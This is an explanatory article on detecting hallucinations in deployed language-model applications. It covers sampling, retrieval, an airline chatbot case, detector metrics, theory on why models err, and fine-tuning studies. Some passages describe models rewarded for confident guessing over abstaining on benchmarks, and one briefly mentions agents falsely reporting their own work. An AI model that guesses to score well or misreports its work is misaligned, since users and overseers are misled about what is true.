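# Runtime hallucination detection in deployed language-model applications, and why fine-tuned models still need it

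## What a hallucination is and what a runtime check does

A hallucination is a language model output presented as fact that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. Invented court precedents are a well-known example, and a more ordinary one is a refund rule that appears nowhere in a company's policy. The error usually reads as fluently as the correct text around it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the term has been criticized for likening software to a person, but it is still widely used. Runtime hallucination detection means checking a live application's answers before or soon after the user sees them.

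### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introductory guide, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

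A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is

p(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a toy case in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "cat" with a score of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

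| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(The paper gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at temperatures 0.5 and 2, but these do not follow from its scores.) A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, uses the term "greedy" for the limiting case of temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token.

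No step of this loop looks anything up. Each token's probability reflects how likely it is to follow the preceding text, and a likely continuation can be untrue. Suppose a model has written "Submit your refund request within". A number has to come next, and 30, 60 and 90 all fit grammatically. The loop will produce one of them even if the company has no such deadline.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval

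The scores depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of this adjustment happens in pre-training, when the model predicts the next token at each position in trillions of tokens of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

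Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller set of examples. In the supervised form, each example pairs an instruction with a desired response, and the training objective is still to predict the next token. Barolo notes that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, used roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations; modern systems often use millions. A company can fine-tune the model again on its own material, often with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both kinds of fine-tuning shift the model's probabilities towards a wanted style or task, but factual errors remain.

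Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes the prompt but not the model's weights. A search component finds documents relevant to the user's question, and the software adds their text to the prompt before the model answers. A company can therefore update a rule by editing a page. It can also compare the answer with the retrieved text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists another advantage of RAG, which is that the system can more safely refuse to answer when the evidence is missing. However, the model still generates its reply token by token, and the retrieved text makes some continuations more likely without ruling any out.

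### An airline's support assistant

An airline might run a support assistant of this kind on its website. When a passenger types a question, the system fetches the matching policy pages and a language model answers from them. A similar case has really happened, although the software was different.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, but the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused.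 One of its representatives later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air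 Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The case did not involve an AI hallucination, although commentators often cite it as one. An Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. The reasoning on liability did not depend on the technology, so it could plausibly extend to a language model. The case did not test this, however, and Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, told National Magazine that a customer who knows AI systems make mistakes may find it harder to show that relying on one was reasonable.

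### False answers and unsupported answers

The chatbot's answer to Moffatt was wrong about the airline's policy, and the airline's own page contradicted it. An answer can have either fault without the other. A factual error is a false statement. An unsupported statement is one that the supplied source contradicts or does not address. Researchers also use the terms factuality and faithfulness hallucinations, as in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025).

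Suppose the airline's assistant explains the bereavement fare and adds that Toronto is three hours ahead of Vancouver. The addition is true but unsupported, because no policy page mentions it. Now suppose a policy page promises free cancellation within 48 hours, but the airline has since cut the period to 24 hours and forgotten to edit the page. An assistant that repeats the 48-hour figure misinforms the passenger, even though the page fully supports its answer.

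The second problem appeared publicly in 2024 in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. Google intended them to show only information backed up by top web results, as it explained in *AI Overviews*. But one summary recommended an eighth of a cup of glue to thicken pizza sauce. Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)* traced the tip to a decade-old joke on Reddit.

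Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give the distinction a formal shape. They treat an answer as a set of claims and compare these with a reference text R:

- The answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim that R does not entail, meaning that R could be true and the claim still false.
- The answer is factually wrong if it contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or one specific claim, such as a name or a date, that is untrue.

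The second definition treats the reference as correct. That is reasonable for a quiz's answer key, which is the kind of reference the definition was written for, but less reasonable for a policy page that may be out of date.

Their experiment shows how much the choice matters. They asked language models to mark quiz answers as hallucinated or not, and compared the marks with a human annotator's judgement of factual correctness. The annotator accepted 147 of 300 answers from the small model Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of those 147 as hallucinated when its instruction stressed faithfulness to the reference, and 40 when the instruction stressed factual correctness. The references were very short, so almost any elaboration went beyond them. The gap should be narrower when the references are full policy pages. Claude Opus 4.7 was far less sensitive to the change of instruction.

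Unsupported answers from commercial RAG products are often correct. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded 1,000 documents into three such products and asked 1,000 questions, 18 of which the documents could not answer. They put those 18 questions to each product three times, for 54 attempts per product. OpenAI's product answered 12 times and was right 6 times, Google's answered 53 times and was right 33 times, and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times and was right 6 times. In total, 45 of the 74 unsupported answers were correct. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small sample. Still, about 39% of the unsupported answers were wrong, compared with 2 to 3% of all the answers the products gave. Lack of support therefore makes an error much more likely but doesn't prove one. The correct answers presumably came from pre-training on public facts,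 which is little help with questions about one airline's refund rules.

### One answer through a runtime check

Suppose a passenger writes to the airline's assistant: "I have already flown home from the funeral. Can I still get the bereavement fare?" The search component fetches the bereavement page, which does not allow requests made after travel. The model replies that the passenger can apply within 90 days.

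Before the reply reaches the screen, the application passes the question, the page and the reply to a detector. Some detectors also use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computed while writing. The application can supply these only if the airline runs the model itself or the model's provider exposes them. The detector returns a score, say 0.91 on a scale where higher means more suspect. The airline has set a threshold of 0.5, so the application flags the reply and can then withhold it or send the passenger to a member of staff.

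Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, sells a check of this kind. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check takes a source, a query and a response and returns two scores, one for grounding in the source and one for relevance to the query. Here a low score, rather than a high one, is suspect. At a threshold of 0.7, the check blocks any response with either score below that. The relevance score catches replies that are supported by the source but don't answer the question, such as one that correctly quotes the late-payment fee on a credit card when the customer asked about charges on a bank account.

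Testing before release measures average accuracy on a fixed set of questions whose right answers the testers know. In the trial by Do Rosario and colleagues, the three products were right on 97 to 98% of the questions they answered. A figure like that helps an airline choose a product, but it can't show whether the reply now on its way to a passenger is wrong. A runtime check has to judge that single reply without an answer key, and the question may be one nobody has asked before. Researchers evaluating a detector use an answer key only to score its output, without giving the key to the detector, as Valjakka and colleagues point out for several published methods.

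### Measuring a detector

Measuring a detector requires answers that people have already marked as right or wrong. The ten answers below are invented examples of what the airline's assistant might say. The detector compares each one with the policy pages.

| Assistant's answer | True? | Supported by the pages? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can claim the bereavement fare after travel | No | No | 0.91 |
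| Toronto is three hours ahead of Vancouver | Yes | No | 0.84 |
| The fare covers the death of a close friend | No | No | 0.77 |
| A second checked bag is free | No | No | 0.65 |
| You must request the bereavement fare before you fly | Yes | Yes | 0.52 |
| The fare covers the death of a parent | Yes | Yes | 0.44 |
| You can cancel free of charge within 48 hours | No | Yes (old page) | 0.31 |
| Every fare includes one cabin bag | Yes | Yes | 0.22 |
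| Check-in closes 60 minutes before departure | Yes | Yes | 0.15 |
| Small dogs may travel in the cabin | Yes | Yes | 0.08 |

If the target is factual errors, the detector should flag the four false answers and none of the six true ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the top five answers, three of which are false.

- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
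- The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong: 3 of 5, or 60%.

All three change with the threshold. At 0.7, the detector flags only the three highest-scoring answers. The false positive rate halves to 17% and precision rises to 67%, but the detector catches only two of the four errors. At 0.3, it catches all four but also flags half of the correct answers.

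AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. *Classification*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, gives the same interpretation. A perfect detector reaches 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5. Four wrong and six correct answers form 24 pairs. The claim about fares after travel outscores all six correct answers, the claims about the close friend and the second bag outscore five each, and the outdated cancellation rule outscores three. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

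If the target is unsupported statements instead and every score stays the same, the remark about time zones becomes a correct catch, and the outdated cancellation rule becomes an answer the detector was right to pass. The true positive rate at 0.5 rises to 100%, precision to 80% and the AUROC to 1.0. The detector was comparing answers with pages and made no ranking errors on that task, but a passenger who cancels after 30 hours still has to pay.

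## Why trained models still make factual errors

Training texts contain falsehoods, and a model that learns from them will repeat some. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even pre-training on error-free text produces base models that make errors. They also argue that later training leaves many of these errors in place because the tests that developers use to rank models reward guessing.

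"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of its first author Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the date and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

### Writing and judging

The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in some sense harder, since a model that writes only valid statements must avoid all the invalid ones.

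Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements V and errors E. The training text contains only valid ones. For the judging task, half the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to mark a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then:

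generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

- The generation error is the probability that the model writes a statement from E.
- The classification error is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
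- δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that scores above 1/|E| and the share of training text that does.

The inequality holds for any base model, whatever its architecture, as long as the training distribution contains no errors. If it does contain some, the authors expect even higher error rates. But the result is informative only when the last two terms are small. For a yes-or-no question |V| / |E| is 1, and the inequality then permits an error rate of zero. (The paper has a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.)

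Pre-training tends to make δ small. Suppose the model gives too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off. Scaling their probabilities up by the same factor, and scaling the rest down to compensate, would lower the loss that pre-training minimizes. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a δ near zero.

The factor of 2 comes from considering the two possible mistakes on the judging test:

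- **The model accepts an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts it only if its probability is above 1/|E|, so the error contributes at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
- **The model rejects a valid statement.** Training text puts some probability on this statement, but the model gives it no more than 1/|E|. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the cut-off. Valid statements there can absorb at most |V| / |E| in total, and errors take the rest.

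The lower bound can be close to the actual error rate, as in the example of one person's birthday. A model that has no information about the person gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true birthday. The true birthday makes up half the test, so the classification error is 1/2. No statement scores above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The inequality therefore gives a generation error of at least 363/364, close to the actual figure of 364/365.

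### Weak models and missing facts

The inequality means that explaining why classifiers fail also explains why models write falsehoods. One reason classifiers fail is that a model may be too weak for the task. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an older language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next word and gets half of the completions wrong on average.

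Modern models still make factual errors. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and correctly counts one D.

Even a better model cannot supply a fact that it has never seen and cannot infer. For example, it cannot work out a person's birthday from their name or job, and it cannot work out a particular airline's refund deadline without having seen it.

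For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive an error rate from the training data. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and one way of writing it. "I don't know" also counts as valid. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which:

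generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model makes errors on at least 18% of birthday questions. The usual summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% errors, leaves out these corrections. They matter more for smaller datasets. With 1 million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%.

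The paper also gives an upper bound on the error rate, using a simple algorithm that memorizes every birthday in the training text and picks random dates for everyone else, abstaining at the same rate as in the training text. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and in the larger example its error rate is at most about 20.1%. So 20% is close to the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed for a calibrated model.

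These errors fall on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data, not on the singletons, which the algorithm has memorized. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from that data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species.

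The proof uses the fact that training cannot depend on an answer that is absent from the data, so it would produce the same model whichever date was correct. One can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were chosen at random after training. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, its judgements about those birthdays will be wrong half the time on average, and doubling that error rate gives the full share of missing facts.

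The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If two people have one mention each and eight people have six mentions each, 20% of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 2 in 50, or 4%. The error rate also applies when users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. A service should expect more errors if most of its questions are about obscure people, and fewer if most are about Einstein.

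### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Further training could teach a base model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 30% chance, for example, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

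They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns zero. If c is the probability of being right, the expected score of a guess is

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score (in the sense that its training favours high scores) should answer only above the target. For a guess with 30% confidence, the results are:

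| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Expected score of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers on a scale, but even there an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not change the incentive to guess much as long as the main leaderboards keep rewarding it, so they would rather add penalties for wrong answers to established benchmarks.

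Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how misleading accuracy can be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models:

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Across all questions, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a one-point penalty for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

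This comparison supports the claim about scoring, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in other ways. The paper doesn't include an experiment with the same model trained under both scoring rules. Its causal claim depends on how strongly developers train and select models for benchmark accuracy, which probably varies between companies. Fine-tuning can also introduce errors when the training examples contain facts that are new to the model.

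### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so the theorem does not prove that language models will always hallucinate, though it is sometimes taken as proof of this. The inequality allows for abstention through δ. Suppose 80% of the training examples for a birthday question give the date and 20% say that it is unknown. The always-abstaining model says "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 20%, so δ is 0.8. Twice its classification error is also 0.8, so the two cancel out and the minimum error rate falls to zero.

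Kalai and colleagues describe a model that would not hallucinate. It answers questions stored in a database, does calculations, and abstains from everything else. They present it as a counterexample to claims that hallucination is inevitable, including Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Their theorem rules out a base model that is well calibrated and also makes no errors on facts it could not have learned. Later training can break the calibration. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs.

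A model that abstains to avoid errors can also withhold valid answers. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A database that abstains whenever it has no stored answer avoids invalid outputs but can't produce the full range of valid ones. Abstaining often doesn't eliminate errors either: gpt-5-thinking-mini left more than half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and still got 26% of all the questions wrong.

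To abstain well, a model also needs a reliable estimate of its own chance of being right. If it is 90% confident in an invented refund deadline, it will give that deadline even if told to answer only when at least 75% confident. Retrieval reduces the number of facts a model has to remember, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful. The airline from the previous section could reasonably prefer a cautious assistant, since staff can take over when it abstains, but the airline would still need to know which of the remaining answers to doubt.

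### Error rates of current models

Companies report that their newer models make fewer factual errors, although the published tests rarely show how often users encounter them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of the model on anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The difference was largest at the fastest settings, where the model does little reasoning before it answers. The card covers agents' false reports about their own work separately, as a form of deception.

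These error rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were prone to hallucination, and it expects the rates to be much lower in ordinary use. The selection may also favor a new model. If some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with the same overall accuracy but different mistakes would do better than Sol on those prompts. Astra's improvement may still be real, but its size on this test is a poor guide to the improvement an average user would notice.

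OpenAI has used the same kind of test for later releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, each include a section on cases flagged by users. The addendum covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI advertises in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* as "a significant step up on factuality and coding". Anthropic has also reported progress. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models, did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card.

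For ordinary use, a clearer but older set of figures comes from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

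A low error rate per claim can still leave errors in many responses, because each response contains several claims. The figures imply about one incorrect claim for every three responses from gpt-5-thinking, and about one per response from GPT-4o. All four models could search the web while answering.

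## What fine-tuning does to a model's facts

An airline whose assistant keeps getting refund rules wrong might fine-tune the model on a few thousand questions and answers about its policies. The model can learn many of these facts, but it may start to get other questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. How much it loses depends on the training examples and the method. Some kinds of fine-tuning reduce factual errors, often by making the model decline to answer more often.

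### Known and unknown facts

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that training a model to state facts it had not learned in pre-training would make it more likely to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

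They first had to find out which answers the model could already produce. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the answer at temperature zero and 16 random answers at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. This sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Answers at temperature zero | Share of questions |
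|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but at least one random answer is | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right, and neither is any random answer | 36% |

Next they fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size, each with a different share of facts the model didn't know. None of the test questions appeared in these sets, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training. A fall in test accuracy during fine-tuning therefore meant that the model was becoming less able to use facts it had already learned.

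The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference, but they did more harm as training continued. After 50 passes, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts had dropped from 37.5% to 25.8% on the full test and from 95.6% to 55.8% on highly known questions.

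A simple equation fits the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is known and half unknown. Learning the known half raises the predicted accuracy to 40.6%, and learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%. Gekhman and colleagues measured higher accuracies for this mixture (43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes), but the drop was also about four points.

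The equation had the same form for kinds of question that were absent from the training set, but the effects were smaller. A model that learns where unfamiliar places are could therefore become less accurate about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggested stopping training early or removing the unknown facts, but if a team is fine-tuning a model to teach it new facts, either step would keep the model from learning many of them.

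### New facts as the cause

The 2024 experiment used one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated it on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and added a control that isolates the cause. They used only the highly known and unknown questions, and trained on 8,000 of each. They kept a separate group of highly known questions out of training to measure how it affected facts the models already knew.

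The smallest model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, learned the question format in the first one or two passes, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the new facts, that accuracy fell to 78%, and it stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all of them. In the control, which trained on the 8,000 known facts alone, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable and ended at 96%. The new facts therefore caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. The two larger models ended at 85 to 86% with new facts in the training set, compared with 95 to 97% without them.

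The models lost more accuracy on less secure facts. On "maybe known" questions, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% in the small model and by 18 to 19 points in the larger ones. The control, which used known facts alone, also did some harm, cutting the small model's accuracy on "weakly known" questions from about 15–17% to 4–5%. The mixed training set left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts may make weakly known ones harder to recall. An airline that tests its fine-tuned model only on famous facts would miss both effects.

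### Interference between similar names

The forgetting has at least three possible explanations. Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model could be learning to answer regardless of what it has learned about the subject. It could be running out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or a weight change that stores a fact about one name could also alter the output for similar names.

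Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but never more than 4 points with up to a million random identifiers.

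A habit of answering should have caused the same damage in both cases, and so should a shortage of room. The third explanation, interference, predicts the difference. It also predicts that partly name-like strings should cause intermediate damage, which Kaplan and colleagues checked with 10,000 facts of each type:

| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy (points) |
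|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Pieces of real names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Pieces of real names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the names, which would be 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction.

The paper explains the pattern by treating the model as a memory that pairs each name with an answer. The name has an internal vector k, called its key. When a training step stores a fact about a new name, the score of any answer y for an old name changes by approximately

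change in score = η × a × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how strongly the step favours answer y, and the last term is the overlap between the two keys. Storing "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for every name in proportion to its overlap with Bergadena. Milan's overlap is large, so after enough such steps Greece can overtake Italy as the model's answer for Milan. Storing the same fact about Loc_fcfb46ee takes an equally strong step, but it barely raises the score of Greece for Milan because the two keys barely overlap. Old answers that led by only a small margin should flip first, which fits the heavier losses on "maybe known" facts. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. It predicts which facts are more at risk, but not how many the model will lose in a given training run.

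Kaplan and colleagues also count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their result is good evidence that a habit of answering does not explain why models lose facts, but fine-tuning could still make a model more likely to invent answers to questions it could never have answered.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mixture of facts matters as well as their number. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They further pre-trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 2,000 of these people, making them "known", and left the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes, using only unknown people for one of them. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than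 half relative to a model fine-tuned only on known people. Answers about the other attributes and about real-world facts also got worse.

Accuracy declined slowly until unknown examples dominated, provided the training set kept some known examples of the affected attribute. Without any, even a small number of unknown examples reduced accuracy severely. An airline that fine-tunes a model only on its own unpublished policies could easily build a training set with no known examples.

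Dang and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relatively more to the words around it. A penalty that kept the attention outputs close to their original values reduced the forgetting, so the shift in attention probably contributes to it. The damage also spread to other tasks, and similar wording mattered more than similar meaning. Performance fell by 17% on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 7% on tasks with different wording and the same meaning. This is also relevant to the Bergadena result, since names built from pieces of real names resemble them in spelling as well as in kind.

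### Methods that limit forgetting

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called KnownPatch, which puts a small share of known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Even 5% gave much better results than training on the same data in shuffled order.

Kaplan and colleagues borrow a method called self-distillation from research on continual learning. They train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy as the "teacher". The model then trains on the full set, new facts included, with an extra penalty for drifting away from the teacher's outputs:

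total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

distillation loss = τ² × the average over tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

The task loss is the usual next-token prediction loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. Both sets of probabilities use temperature τ, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The experiment sets τ to 0.5 and λ to 1.

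A simpler option is to update only the attention layers and freeze everything else. The results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B were:

| Method | Held-out old facts correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | None in the training set |

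Self-distillation reduced the fall from about 15 points to about 2 and still taught the model nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned hardly any new ones. This method suits a company that wants to change the assistant's tone or format, but not one that wants to teach it refund rules. LoRA, which many companies use, helped only a little, and other methods that restrict weight changes did no better. The interference account fits these results, since a general limit on weight changes doesn't target the ones that alter old answers, while self-distillation directly penalizes changes in the outputs.

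(One of the paper's appendices warns that updating the whole attention block is not enough, and that only a single part of it should change. But the paper's own results for the small model show the whole block doing as well as any single part, so a team should test this on its own model.)

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and used a judge model to compare the answers with reference answers:

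| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred to the reference | Known facts correct at the end | Fall from the peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 |

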